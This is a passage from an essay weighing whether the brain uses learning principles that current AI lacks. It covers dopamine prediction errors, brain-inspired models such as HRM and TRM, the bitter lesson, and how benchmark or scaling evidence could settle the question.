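The best-tested link between reward in the brain and machine learning concerns dopamine, a neuromodulator. In the 1990s Wolfram Schultz and colleagues recorded from dopamine neurons in monkeys that received juice after a signal. At first the neurons fired when the juice came. After training they fired at the signal instead, and if no juice followed, their firing dropped at the moment it was due. Peter Dayan and other theorists recognised this pattern from temporal-difference learning, a method that Richard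 Sutton had developed for computers. Its central quantity is the reward-prediction error:

δ = r + γV(next) − V(now)

Here r is the reward just received, and V is the total future reward the learner expects from a given situation. The number γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. After each step, the learner adds a fraction of δ to V(now).

Suppose a light comes on, a tone follows, and then the animal gets juice worth 1. Both values start at 0, γ is 1, and each update is half the error.

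| Trial | Error from light to tone | Error from tone to juice | New value of light | New value of tone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 + 0 − 0 = 0 | 1 + 0 − 0 = 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0 + 0.5 − 0 = 0.5 | 1 + 0 − 0.5 = 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.75 |

On the first trial, only the tone gains value, because it came just before the juice. On the second, the tone's new value produces an error one step earlier, so the light gains value too. After many trials, both values are close to 1 and the juice causes no error. The light, which arrives without warning, now causes an error of about 1. If the juice doesn't come, the error at that moment is 0 − 1 = −1, which matches the drop in the monkeys' dopamine.

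DeepMind's Atari program used a form of this method, but the simple reinforcement learning that Patel described for language models has no value function. Marblestone said it was "kind of crazy that this is working". A value function could show which step of a long attempt helped. If the estimated chance of solving a problem rises from 0.2 to 0.7 at the fourth step, that step gets an error of +0.5, while a step that doesn't change the estimate gets an error of zero. The brain seems to use a principle here that AI researchers already know but sometimes leave out.

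A later version predicts the range of possible rewards as well as the average. Suppose an animal receives 10 drops of juice half the time and none otherwise. The ordinary method learns a value of 5, the same as for a steady 5 drops. Now take a neuron that responds three times as strongly to good surprises as to bad ones. Its value v settles where the two balance:

3 × ½ × (10 − v) = ½ × v, so v = 7.5

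A neuron with the opposite bias settles at 2.5. A population with many different biases can therefore represent the risk. DeepMind researchers had already used a distributional method in AI. In 2020, Will Dabney and colleagues found signs of it in recordings from mice. Different dopamine neurons switched from signalling a worse-than-expected reward to signalling a better-than-expected one at different reward sizes, as the theory predicts.

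Neuroscientists still dispute how much of dopamine activity the formula explains. Zador and colleagues cite recent work in which dopamine signals vary between brain regions more than they would if they all carried the same error. A fly has about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron, which signal to different compartments of the brain region where the fly learns associations. In 2022 Huijeong Jeong and colleagues went further, arguing that a method that looks back from a reward to find its likely causes explains dopamine in mice better than one that predicts future rewards.

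Many separate dopamine signals would fit Byrnes's scheme, which needs a different supervisory signal for each kind of predictor. Temporal-difference learning is a known principle, but what each of the other dopamine signals measures is still unknown. The learning rule could also change if a rival theory such as Jeong's is right.

### Predicting any part from any other

Marblestone's second suggestion is that each area of the cortex may learn to predict any part of its input from any other part, which he calls omnidirectional inference. One area might predict sights from sounds, and another might predict that a muscle is about to tense or that the person is about to laugh. A language model, by contrast, is trained only to predict what comes next from everything so far.

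Learning to predict one thing from another doesn't guarantee being able to predict in the other direction. Suppose that it rained on 25 of 100 days, and people carried umbrellas on 20 of the rainy days and 20 of the dry ones. The chance of seeing umbrellas when it rains is then 20/25, or 80%, but the chance of rain when people carry umbrellas is 20/40, or 50%. A learner trained only to predict umbrellas from the weather could know the first figure without being able to work out the second. One that had learned how often each combination of weather and umbrellas occurs could work out both.

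In principle, a language model has also learned how often every combination occurs. Multiplying its probabilities for each successive token gives the probability of a whole sentence, so it could compare every way of filling a gap. With two missing tokens and a vocabulary of 100,000, it would have to check 10 billion pairs. Models usually fill gaps without this search, because they have learned to treat the incomplete sentence as a question and answer it in the text that follows. But training in one direction still affects their answers. In 2023 Lukas Berglund and colleagues asked GPT-4 to name celebrities' parents, and it was right 79% of the time. When they gave it the parent and asked for the famous child, it was right only 33% of the time.

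Patel asked why engineers couldn't solve this by changing which tokens they hide, or mask, during training. A standard language model masks all later tokens, but engineers can mask any others instead. *Enabling Physical AI through Biological Principles* (Olin-Ammentorp, 2025) cites work in which a different masking strategy let language models learn to predict sentences backwards. Many image models already learn by filling in missing patches, and the best small-data model in the BabyLM studies learned to fill in missing words.

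Marblestone agreed that this might be enough. But he worried that a network trained to fill a gap in the middle of a picture might not be able to fill one on the left, whereas a really powerful inference system could predict whichever part was needed at the time. An input with 20 parts, each of which may be known, unknown or the thing to predict, has 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion, possible arrangements. But a network doesn't have to be trained on every arrangement, just as it doesn't have to be trained on every possible sentence. Training with randomly varied masks could teach it to handle new ones, and experiments can measure how well it does.

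The brain might also compute its answers differently from an artificial neural network. A network usually goes from evidence to answer in one pass, because training has built the inference into its weights. Another method, sampling, proposes many possible causes and keeps those that explain the evidence. Neurons fire somewhat at random, which would suit sampling, but people recognise things in a fraction of a second, which leaves little time for it. Marblestone thinks the brain must do at least part of the inference in a single pass. Language models may have moved towards sampling, since a chain of thought often tries one approach, rejects it and tries another.

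Omnidirectional inference would also help with planning. If the cortex can predict rewards from plans, it could also assume a high reward and infer a plan that would lead to it. Omnidirectional inference is a well-known goal, and masked training is one published way to pursue it. The cortex could still use a new principle to achieve it, though Marblestone allows that it may use "crappy versions of backprop".

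### LeCun's world models

Marblestone told Patel that much of this resembles what LeCun has argued for years. LeCun favours energy-based models, which give any combination of facts a number, called its energy. The energy is low if the facts are compatible, such as heavy rain and a wet street, and high if they aren't, such as heavy rain and a dry street. To fill in a missing fact, the system holds the known ones fixed and looks for the value that gives the lowest energy, so the same model can infer any of the facts from the others.

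His best-known design, the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture (JEPA), also changes what the network predicts. A model that predicts the next frame of a video pixel by pixel has to predict how every leaf on a tree will move. JEPA converts the present and future frames into abstract descriptions, then predicts the future frame's description from the present one's. The descriptions can leave out the leaves and keep the car that is about to turn. But a network could reduce its error to zero by giving every frame the same description, so designers have to add something that forces different scenes to get different descriptions.

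LeCun wants to use such predictions as a world model, so that an agent can compare the likely results of several actions before choosing one. In his 2022 plan for autonomous machines, fixed, inborn functions score the results, and a trained part learns to predict those scores. This is close to Byrnes's division between a steering subsystem and learned predictors. LeCun's ideas may prove better than next-token prediction, but he has already published them, and engineers can train JEPA with backpropagation. If this is what AI lacks, the principle is already known and still has to be scaled up.

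### What a body might add

In August 2025 the US National Science Foundation brought together about seventy researchers and programme managers to discuss what neuroscience could offer AI. Zador and colleagues' account of three gaps in AI came out of that meeting. The gaps are in physical skill, learning after training and efficiency. The first has been known since at least 1988, when the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that chess and logic are easy for computers but walking and catching a ball are very hard.

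For each gap, the workshop proposed principles from biology. One is to design the body and its controller together. Tendons store and release energy like springs, which leaves the nervous system less to control. A human fingertip has about 240 touch receptors per square centimetre. Another principle is to organise control in layers. A reflex steadies the eyes about 10 milliseconds after the head moves, and the cerebellum slowly recalibrates that reflex when someone gets new glasses. Both principles matter for robots, but engineers already knew them. Rodney Brooks, for example, was building robots with layered controllers in the 1980s.

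The workshop also emphasised that neuromodulators control when and how much each part of the brain learns. Noradrenaline, for example, signals novelty and shifts an animal towards exploring. Engineers already adjust how fast a network learns, so this kind of component is known, but they don't know what settings the brain uses. Sparse computation, in which few neurons fire at any moment, mainly saves energy. The idea of combining fast and slow learning has also been published, but nobody has made it work well at scale.

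Prediction through interaction is the strongest candidate for something that language models lack. Zador and colleagues point out that a child has spent months picking things up before she learns the word "heavy", whereas a model learns it from other words. Acting also helps to distinguish cause from correlation. Someone who only watched the street would see that umbrellas and rain go together but couldn't be sure which causes which. They could find out by closing the umbrellas and seeing whether it kept raining. A language model can't do this itself, though its training text contains many reports from people who tried such things.

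In an earlier paper from the workshop, Fellous, Cauwenberghs and colleagues went further and proposed that a body is "necessary (but not necessarily sufficient)" for general intelligence. Their main reason was that every agreed example of an intelligent agent has a body. But every agreed example is also made of living cells, and few people conclude that intelligence requires cells. They also allowed the body to be simulated, so their hypothesis is about acting in a world with physical constraints and getting feedback. They acknowledged that models trained only on text seem to have some internal model of the world, and suggested that these models may show "simulated" rather than "actual" general intelligence. That distinction makes the hypothesis hard to test, because if a model without a body did everything a person can do at a desk, a defender could still call its intelligence simulated.

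Robots have improved without any new principle of learning. Zador and colleagues grant that learned controllers can now guide legged robots over natural terrain and fly racing drones as well as human champions. Researchers trained these controllers with reinforcement learning, largely in simulation. The controllers' success supports the workshop's view that interaction matters, but also shows that existing methods can learn from interaction.

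Passive data can also teach a model useful things about objects before it controls a robot. In 2023 Google DeepMind built a robot model, RT-2, from a network already trained on pictures and text from the web. In situations that its robot training data hadn't covered, RT-2 succeeded 62% of the time, compared with 32% for an earlier model without that web training. But it still needed examples of robots acting.

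The energy gap is also smaller than it looks, at least once a model is trained. A 20-watt brain producing 150 words a minute, at two tokens per word, uses 4 joules per token. Olin-Ammentorp found that some language models use a similar amount or less on an ordinary graphics chip. But his comparison included any model that scored at least as well as GPT-2, so it doesn't show that a model as capable as a person would use as little energy.

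Olin-Ammentorp still thinks the physical world poses a problem language models mostly avoid. A driver turning a corner may notice an odd rumble near the front right wheel and wonder whether it is serious. A language model can help once she has typed the question, but by then she has picked out the one important sound from the traffic, the weather and the usual noise of the car. A microphone would let the model detect the rumble, but it would still have to learn which sounds matter. In people, inborn drives probably guide much of that learning.

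## What brain-inspired designs have achieved

If the brain uses a principle that AI lacks, building that principle into a machine should improve the machine. Researchers have tried this many times and disagree about how often it has worked.

*Catalyzing Next-Generation Artificial Intelligence through NeuroAI* (Zador, Escola and colleagues, 2022) is a white paper that makes the case for neuroscience. Its 27 authors, including LeCun, Ganguli and Marblestone, credit neuroscience with convolutional networks, reinforcement learning and even the modern computer, and expect a better understanding of the brain to start the next revolution in AI. They propose an "embodied Turing test" as a goal, which an artificial beaver would pass if nobody could tell its dam-building from a real beaver's. They thought that matching animals' perception and movement would take much more work than getting from there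 to human intelligence. AI has since advanced in a different order, with language models doing expert mathematics before any robot could do what a beaver does.

The white paper also concedes that the two fields exchange ideas far less than they used to, and that AI researchers often borrow findings that are decades old. Even so, Zador and colleagues wrote in 2026 that AI's major advances originated in neuroscience. Murray argues in *The promise of NeuroAI* that the influence mostly runs the other way, with engineers solving a hard problem and neuroscientists then using the solution to form theories about the brain.

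### Borrowed, discovered twice or compared afterwards

Much of this dispute can be settled by checking the dates. Convolution is a documented borrowing, since its designers cited Hubel and Wiesel. Part of reinforcement learning was also borrowed. In the early 1980s, Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto built on psychologists' theories of how animals learn to associate a signal with a reward, and Sutton published temporal-difference learning in 1988. The white paper says that neural activity also inspired reinforcement learning, but Schultz's recordings of dopamine neurons came after this work. Computer scientists seem to have independently developed methods similar to those that evolved in the brain.

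Replay also looks like a parallel discovery. Long-Ji Lin described it for computers in 1992, two years before the best-known report of it in sleeping rats.

Other examples are comparisons that people made afterwards. The Transmitter lists dropout, which switches off randomly chosen units during training, as an idea inspired by the unreliability of synapses. But when Hinton and colleagues explained dropout in 2014, they compared it to sexual reproduction, in which a gene has to work well with a random set of other genes. The same list pairs regularisation, which includes weight decay, with the way neurons weaken their synapses when they become too active. Engineers were using weight decay in the 1980s, before Gina Turrigiano and colleagues described this synaptic scaling in 1998.

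The white paper calls attention in neural networks "loosely inspired" by the brain. Dzmitry Bahdanau devised the version for translation that led to the transformer. He remembered thinking of his English exercises at school, where his eyes moved back and forth between the two texts, an observation that required no neuroscience. The transformer then dropped recurrence, a feature that had made earlier language networks more like brains. As The Transmitter points out, a transformer has no internal clock, so a chatbot can't wait ten seconds before answering unless it uses another program.

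AI researchers borrowed several important ideas from neuroscience and psychology, mostly broad ones and mostly before 1990. But a list of these successes can't show how likely the next borrowed idea is to work, because it leaves out the brain-inspired designs that failed. Experiments that compare a network with and without a supposed brain principle are more informative.

### The Hierarchical Reasoning Model

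The best-studied recent case is the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), which the Singapore company Sapient Intelligence released in June 2025. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Hierarchical Reasoning Model*, say that three features of the brain inspired it: higher areas of the cortex form more abstract representations than lower ones, the higher areas work more slowly, and feedback connections let the brain refine its first impressions.

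HRM has two modules, both small transformers. The low-level module runs twice while the high-level module's state stays fixed. The high-level module then updates once, using the result, and its new state gives the low-level module a fresh starting point. After two of these cycles, the network produces an answer from the high-level state. Each cycle has three module runs of four layers each, so a full pass is equivalent to 24 layers.

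An outer loop runs this whole process up to 16 times, for a total of up to 384 layers. Each pass starts from the internal state that the previous one reached. Training uses the correct answer to adjust the network's weights after every pass, a technique called deep supervision. The network also learns when to stop.

Wang and colleagues tested HRM on ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles meant to be easy for people and hard for AI. Each puzzle shows two or three pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must infer the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second and apply it to a new grid. With only 27 million weights and about 1,000 training tasks, HRM solved 40.3% of the first version, ARC-AGI-1, compared with 34.5% for OpenAI's much larger o3-mini-high. HRM also solved 55% of a set of extremely hard Sudokus, while an ordinary transformer of the same size solved none of them.

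These results were striking for such a small network, but larger systems soon did better. By October 2025, a program built around xAI's Grok 4 had reached 79.6% on ARC-AGI-1.

### What carried the gain

ARC Prize, the organisation that runs the puzzles, then tested HRM. According to its paper *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI*, HRM scored 32% on hidden ARC-AGI-1 tasks and 2% on the harder ARC-AGI-2. The drop from about 41% to 32% was fairly large but not a collapse, so the model had some real ability to solve the puzzles. The researchers changed one part of the model at a time to find out where that ability came from.

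| Change | Effect on the ARC-AGI-1 score |
|---|---|
| A plain transformer of the same size in place of the two modules | Within about 5 points of HRM |
| Training with one pass through the outer loop instead of two | 13 points lower |
| Training with one pass instead of eight | About half the score |
| Training on the 400 target tasks only, without 560 others | 31% instead of 41% |
| 30 altered copies of each task instead of 1,000 | Within 4% of the best score |

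The hierarchy that gave HRM its name contributed little to its performance. The transformer did nearly as well without any tuning, even though HRM used more computation. The outer loop produced most of the gain, mainly through its effect on training. A network trained with up to 16 passes scored over 15 points higher than one trained with a single pass, even when both were limited to one pass during testing.

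Wang and colleagues also link the outer loop to the brain, attributing its deep supervision to the principle that brain rhythms regulate when learning occurs. But the research they cite is about brain rhythms as a sign of active learning in infants, which is only distantly related to correcting a network after every pass. ARC Prize notes that the Universal Transformer already combined a similar loop with a learned rule for stopping. The biological explanation therefore adds little to a method that engineers already had.

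Comparing HRM with language models also requires care because they receive a puzzle's example pairs at different stages. HRM trains on the pairs beforehand, together with a code that identifies the puzzle, and doesn't receive them during the test. It can't attempt a puzzle whose code it hasn't trained on. A language model receives the pairs in its context window during the test and has to work out the rule then. HRM's score is legitimate, since it never trained on the answers, but it isn't evidence that the network can handle a new problem as a person does.

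Wang and colleagues offer one more link to the brain. They measured how many independent directions each module's activity varies in, using the participation ratio:

PR = (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

Each λ is the amount of variation in one direction. If the variation is spread equally over ten directions, PR is 10, and if it is all in one direction, PR is 1. After training on Sudokus, the HRM's high-level module had a PR of 90 and its low-level module had a PR of 30, a ratio of about 3. An untrained HRM showed no such difference. Higher areas of the mouse cortex also have a higher PR than lower ones, with a ratio of about 2.25.

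Wang and colleagues suggest that the model has discovered a fundamental principle of organisation, though they acknowledge that the evidence is only a correlation. The high-level module's activity may vary in many directions simply because the module holds the network's current answer, and a hundred different Sudokus have a hundred different answers. Consistent with this, the number of directions rose as the researchers included more puzzles.

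### Taking the biology out

In October 2025, Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau of Samsung dropped the biological reasoning behind HRM. *Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) presents the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), a single two-layer network that replaces both of HRM's modules. She interprets HRM's high-level state as the current answer and its low-level state as working notes. Someone solving a Sudoku on paper does something similar, writing large digits for the answer and small pencil marks for the possibilities. TRM updates its notes six times, uses them to revise its answer, and repeats the process.

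The best versions of TRM had at most 7 million weights, about a quarter as many as HRM, and did better on every test. TRM solved 87.4% of the hard Sudokus, 44.6% of ARC-AGI-1 and 7.8% of ARC-AGI-2. When Jolicoeur-Martineau gave it two separate networks, as in HRM, its Sudoku score fell to 82.4%.

Her most informative ablation tests credit assignment. HRM sends errors back through only its last two steps, a shortcut that Wang and colleagues defended partly because a brain could plausibly do it. TRM uses ordinary backpropagation through a full cycle of updates to its notes and answer. When TRM used HRM's shortcut, the feature closest to a brain's supposed limitations, it scored only 56.5% on the Sudokus, about 31 points lower.

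*Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues, 2025) found that a substantial part of TRM's puzzle score comes from solving many altered copies of each puzzle and taking a vote. *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?* (2026) found that HRM tends to settle into the first stable state it reaches, which may be a wrong solution. That doesn't look much like the deliberate planning that HRM's high-level module was supposed to provide.

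Repeated computation itself has held up well. In *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026), HRM and simpler looped transformers steadily corrected their mistakes over 16 steps, while a plain transformer did not improve. This partly supports the 2022 white paper's complaint that large language models did not exploit the power of recurrence. But loops are among the oldest tools in computing, so engineers hardly needed to study the brain to think of using them.

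One of HRM's brain principles has also survived in a simpler form. Glass, Zhang and Swoboda (2026), in *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models*, replaced TRM's answer and notes with a single state whose parts change at different speeds:

new value = (1 − a) × old value + a × network's output

With a = 1, a part takes on the latest output completely. With a = 1/49, it moves about 2% of the way toward that output, so if it starts at 0 and the output stays at 1, it reaches about 0.35 after 21 steps. The network's answer depends only on the slower half of the parts. This version scored 91.2% on Sudoku at the end of training. The score was 81.9% when every part changed at the same moderate speed, and 55% with no averaging.

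Different speeds therefore helped, as Wang and colleagues had supposed, but separate modules for planning and detail were unnecessary. Glass and colleagues argue that different speeds help prevent the network from memorising the training puzzles, because an intermediate result has to persist before it can affect the answer. They also point out that recurrent networks with several timescales are a classic idea, so if the brain works this way too, it uses a principle that AI researchers have already discovered.

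### Dragon Hatchling and the Thousand Brains Project

In 2025 the company Pathway introduced Dragon Hatchling, a language model that it describes as a missing link between the transformer and the brain. Its artificial neurons interact through local connections, and only about 5% of the neurons are active at a time. While the model processes a text, connections between neurons that are active together grow stronger, as Hebb proposed for the brain, and these temporary changes serve as its memory of the earlier text.

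In Pathway's own tests, Dragon Hatchling performed about as well as GPT-2-style transformers on language and translation, at sizes from 10 million to 1 billion weights. Brain-like designs often do much worse than standard ones, so this is an achievement. But matching an older transformer doesn't show that the brain-like features add an ability. The model also learns its lasting weights by backpropagation, and the version that runs on graphics chips is closely related to a known simplification of attention. The strongest claim for the design may be that a network is easier to interpret when few of its neurons are active.

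The Thousand Brains Project departs further from deep learning. Jeff Hawkins, who co-wrote its white paper, starts from Mountcastle's idea that the cortex repeats one basic unit. He proposes that every cortical column learns models of whole objects by tracking where its patch of skin or retina is on the object. The columns then vote on what the object is. If one finger feels a handle, which could belong to a mug or a jug, and another feels a wide rim, which could belong to a mug or a bowl, the columns settle on a mug because only a mug fits both.

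The project's software, Monty, works this way and does not use backpropagation. Its developers reported in 2025 that it could recognise 77 simulated household objects and their orientation, learn from few views, and add new objects without forgetting old ones. They also reported that training it took far less computation than training a vision transformer. Deep learning lacks these strengths, but Monty has shown them on a narrow task that suits its design. It stores explicit three-dimensional models of objects, so it is unsurprising that learning a new object doesn't overwrite an old one. Nobody has shown that the same method can learn language or mathematics, though Hawkins expects it to extend to abstract ideas.

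The published results for both designs come mainly from their developers. This matters because, although the scores HRM's developers reported largely held up, their explanation of those scores did not.

### The bitter lesson

In his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson", Sutton argued that methods that exploit growing computing power eventually beat methods that rely on researchers' knowledge of a subject. His argument is a general reason to expect brain-inspired designs to lose. Chess programs that searched huge numbers of moves beat those with more human understanding of chess, and the same happened in Go, speech recognition and vision. In his view, building in knowledge helps at first, so researchers keep doing it, but it holds a system back in the long run.

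Sutton's bitter lesson is an argument against building in knowledge of how to solve particular problems, such as a rule telling a Go program to take the corners first. A rule that raises the value of positions that led to wins, by contrast, is a learning principle that works equally well for backgammon. Sutton explicitly favours general methods of search and learning, and he helped to develop one of them from theories of animal behaviour. The bitter lesson therefore doesn't rule out a principle from the brain if it is general and improves with more computation.

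This distinction separates the designs better than their resemblance to a brain does. Monty's three-dimensional object models are built-in knowledge about space, so Sutton's argument applies directly to them. A range of speeds is a much more general feature. Marblestone's innate rewards are harder to classify, because a reward for looking at faces includes knowledge of what matters but not of how to recognise a person.

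Even for built-in knowledge, the lesson generalises from a few famous cases and doesn't specify when one approach will overtake another. An approach that will lose in thirty years may be the best one for the next ten. The lesson also doesn't clearly favour today's language models. Sutton told Patel in 2025 that these models depend heavily on human knowledge in text, and that he expected systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them.

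### The wrong principle, or too little money

Defenders of brain-inspired AI can reply that neuroscientists haven't yet found the right principle, so failures with the wrong ones prove little. They may be right, but if they give this reply after every failure, no experiment can count against their view.

The reply is testable only if its proponents name the principle, the ability it should improve, and a version of the network that lacks only that principle before the experiment is run. For example, someone could predict that forcing every part of a network to change at the same speed will lower its score on hard puzzles by at least five points. The experiment by Glass and colleagues supports this prediction for Sudokus. The same person could then predict an equally large loss in a network a thousand times bigger, which nobody has tested.

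Their other reply is that brain-inspired designs have never had comparable resources. This has some merit, since companies have spent years adapting chips and software to the transformer. Researchers could test it by training a brain-inspired design and a transformer with several amounts of computation, tuning both with equal effort, and measuring how the gap changes. Suppose the new design trails by 8 points at first, by 4 with ten times the computation and by 2 with a hundred times. It is catching up, but on that trend it will never overtake the transformer. If it instead trails by 8 points, then by 3, and then leads by 2, there is a good case for spending more on it.

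Equal tuning matters a great deal when comparing designs. Glass and colleagues found that TRM's training data contained rotated mazes with inconsistent solutions. After they corrected the data, TRM's best maze score rose from the published 85.3% to 94.5%, a bigger gain than most new designs achieve.

Sapient has made the most serious attempt to scale up its design. In *HRM-Text*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) turned HRM into a language model with a billion weights and compared it with other designs trained with about the same amount of computation. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many school and university subjects, it scored 60.7%, while the best of the others scored 56.7%. On a reading test, it scored 82.2%, compared with 76.2% and 79.9% for two designs that loop without separate fast and slow modules.

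These results are the best evidence so far for HRM's hierarchy, and they conflict with the puzzle experiments, where the hierarchy hardly mattered. But they don't justify all of Sapient's claims. The company says HRM-Text competes with models that used 96 to 432 times as much computation, but it trained HRM-Text only on questions or instructions paired with responses, whereas most models start with ordinary text. An ordinary transformer went from 40.6% to 53.2% on MMLU when the researchers made it predict only the responses and let it read each question as a whole. Replacing the transformer with HRM added another 7.6 points, so the changes to training raised the score more than the brain-inspired design did.

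If the remaining advantage is real, it supports the efficiency claim, since the transformer learned the same subjects less well with the same amount of computation. Sapient has published its code, so other laboratories can check whether the 7.6-point advantage remains after independent tuning, and whether it grows or shrinks in models ten times as large.

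## What evidence would settle the question

If a company built an AI with human-level generality using ordinary deep learning, that would show that no further principle is necessary. A system that falls short can't show the opposite. The cause may be a missing principle, but it may also be insufficient size, the wrong training data, or a fixable fault.

Even a human-level model built with known methods would need careful interpretation, because training can produce structure that nobody designed. The vision transformer, for example, learned which patches of a picture were neighbours. If researchers found that training had recreated the brain's own method inside a human-level model, that method might be necessary for intelligence, even though nobody had to discover it before building the model.

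Bayes' rule quantifies this asymmetry. It multiplies a person's odds on a claim by how much more likely the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Suppose someone gives a 50% chance to the claim that present methods can never reach human level. If the claim is false, she thinks these methods have a 10% chance of reaching it in any given year. A year without success is certain if the claim is true and 90% likely if it is false, so after one such year her odds go from 1:1 to 10:9 and her belief rises from 50% to 53%. Ten such years would raise it to 74% and fifty to 99.5%. It would never reach 100%, but a single success would reduce it to zero.

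### What one benchmark result is worth

A benchmark covers only a few abilities, so passing one proves much less. Suppose the same person looks at a new set of unfamiliar puzzles. If a principle is missing, she gives AI a 30% chance of passing within a year, perhaps by a shortcut. If nothing is missing, she puts the chance at 60%. Starting again from 50%:

- If an AI passes, her odds become 30:60 and her belief in a missing principle falls to 33%.
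- If none passes, her odds become 70:40 and her belief rises to 64%.

Neither result should change her mind completely. Passes on three independent benchmarks of this kind would lower her probability to 11%, but benchmarks are rarely independent, because they test the same few models and companies train those models with the tests in mind.

She also has to write her figures down before the result comes in. Suppose an AI passes, and she then decides the puzzles never required the missing principle, so a pass was 60% likely whether or not her view is correct. Her belief stays at 50%. She may be right about the puzzles, but then a failure was 40% likely in either case and couldn't have supported her view. A sceptic who counts the failures and explains away the passes will grow more confident whatever happens, as will an enthusiast who counts the passes and blames every failure on too little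 training.

Sometimes an AI model is marked wrong because the test is at fault. The News International's *Is AI ready to rewrite our understanding of physics?* reports that researchers at Yale and elsewhere checked 250 answers that graders had marked wrong on physics benchmarks, and found that only 12 contained a real physics error by the model. One model's score on the CritPt benchmark rose from about 32% to 94%, although the second figure covers only the questions that survived the check and allows four attempts at each. A failure caused by a bad question is equally likely whether or not AI lacks a principle, so it isn't evidence either way.

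### Isolating a principle and transplanting it

To make a convincing case for a missing principle, researchers would first have to state it as a rule and show that disrupting it in the brain takes away a particular ability. They would then add it to an artificial network and compare that network with an otherwise identical one, giving both the same data and computation. The network with the principle should perform better, keep its advantage as both networks grow, and lose it when the researchers remove the principle.

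Replay comes closest to a worked example. In 2009 Gabrielle Girardeau and colleagues gave sleeping rats a brief electrical pulse whenever their hippocampus produced the bursts of activity in which replay occurs. These rats were worse at learning where food was in a maze than rats that received the pulses at other times, so the pulses alone did not explain the difference. Replay also helps artificial networks. In DeepMind's own tests, the deep Q network scored about 317 points at the Atari game Breakout with replay and about 10 without it.

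Yet replay turned out to be unnecessary. In 2016 DeepMind trained another program on many copies of a game at once, which gave it varied experience without storing any, and it beat the earlier program's results across the Atari games. The programs needed varied experience, and replay was only one way to get it, so even a principle that works in both rats and machines may have a substitute.

Marblestone told Patel about an experiment in which his friend Joel Dapello put a model of the brain's main visual area in front of a convolutional network. Dapello and colleagues reported in 2020 that this made networks harder to fool with tiny, deliberately misleading changes to pictures, though somewhat less accurate on ordinary ones. This is the right kind of experiment, but the model was built from well-known facts about the visual cortex, and resisting trick pictures is far from general intelligence.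 Prospective configuration has unusually good support for a principle that AI doesn't already use widely, with evidence from both people and small networks, but nobody has shown that its advantage holds in large networks.

Giving both networks the same data and computation can also hide a principle's benefit. If the brain needs fewer words because it does more computation on each one, a network that uses the brain's method might do poorly when both networks are limited to the same amount of computation but very well when they are limited only to the same amount of text, so researchers would have to run both comparisons.

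### A head start or a steeper slope

A gain at one size can mean two very different things. On many tasks, a network's error falls roughly as a power of the computation C that goes into training it:

error = a × C^(−b)

A new principle might reduce a, which lowers the error by the same proportion at every amount of computation, or increase b, which makes the error fall faster as computation grows. In this invented example, the standard design halves its error with each tenfold increase in computation. The second design has a lower a, and the third has a higher b.

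| Computation | Standard | Head start | Steeper slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 8 | 32 |
| 10 | 8 | 4 | 8 |
| 100 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 1,000 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |

The design with the head start always does as well as the standard one would with ten times the computation, so a company could get the same benefit by buying more chips. The design with the steeper slope is the worst of the three at first, but by the last row the standard design would need a hundred times as much computation to match it. Researchers who stopped at the first row would have rejected the most valuable design. Real error curves are much flatter than these, which makes a head start and a steeper slope harder to tell apart. HRM-Text's advantage over the transformer was measured at only one size, so it could be either.

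Even a steeper slope supports only the efficiency claim, although the standard design may eventually need more computation than anyone can provide. To support the necessity claim, researchers would need to show that the standard design's error levels off before reaching human performance, however much computation it receives, and that adding the principle lets the error keep falling. They would also have to rule out other causes of the plateau, such as limited training text.

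*Foom & Doom 1* cites a 2020 OpenAI study in which transformers outperformed LSTMs, an older kind of recurrent network, along a different curve. The LSTMs predicted the early words of a passage about as well, but they gained little from more than about a hundred tokens of context, while transformers kept improving. Byrnes concludes that the curves of familiar models are no evidence about a new kind of learner. He expects that such a learner could reach human level on a single gaming graphics card, with a thousandth of the computation used to train language models in 2022. Google's PaLM, one of the largest models of that year, took about 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations, so his guess is around 2.5 × 10²¹. That is below 10²², the lowest total that Carlsmith's estimates imply for thirty years of a human brain. Testing the prediction would take little computation if anyone had the algorithm.

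### Physics before Einstein

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has proposed testing whether AI can reproduce a discovery that people have already made. According to Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO*, he would train a system only on knowledge available up to 1911, then see whether it could derive something like general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. "If that is possible, that would be AGI," he said. Judges could compare the system's answer with the known theory, which it couldn't have read.

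*LLMs can't jump* (Zahavy, 2026) uses general relativity to argue that language models lack a mechanism for inventing explanations. A network learns from errors in its predictions, and Newton's physics made almost none in Einstein's day, as The Decoder explains in *Language models can't spark scientific revolutions, but world models might*. The known exception was a small drift in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers had attributed to a hidden planet. Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, expects that a system trained to reduce error would also have proposed a hidden planet. He concedes that a language model could probably derive general relativity if given Einstein's assumptions.

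But Einstein was also dissatisfied because Newton's gravity acts instantly at any distance, while his own 1905 theory doesn't allow any influence to travel faster than light. A machine could learn to look for contradictions between theories as well as for errors in predictions, so the lack of anomalies doesn't show that present methods must fail.

Hassabis's test is also much harder than a test of human-level generality needs to be. A model could be as good as nearly every physicist alive in 1911 and still fail. *The Einstein Test* (2025) presents a similar test as a signal of superintelligence, because a machine that passed would match some of the greatest minds in history.

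### Models that have read only old books

Researchers have begun to build the models that such a test needs. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, trained a model with 13 billion weights on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931. To test whether a model trained without any text about digital computers could learn to program, they put a few short programs in its context window and allowed it 100 attempts at each new problem.

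The model's correct answers were all single lines or small changes to the examples. In the most interesting one, the example program encoded a message by moving every letter five places forward in the alphabet, and the model changed a plus sign to a minus to produce a program that decodes it. Larger models of this kind solved slightly more problems, but models of the same design trained on the modern web, which is full of programs, did far better.

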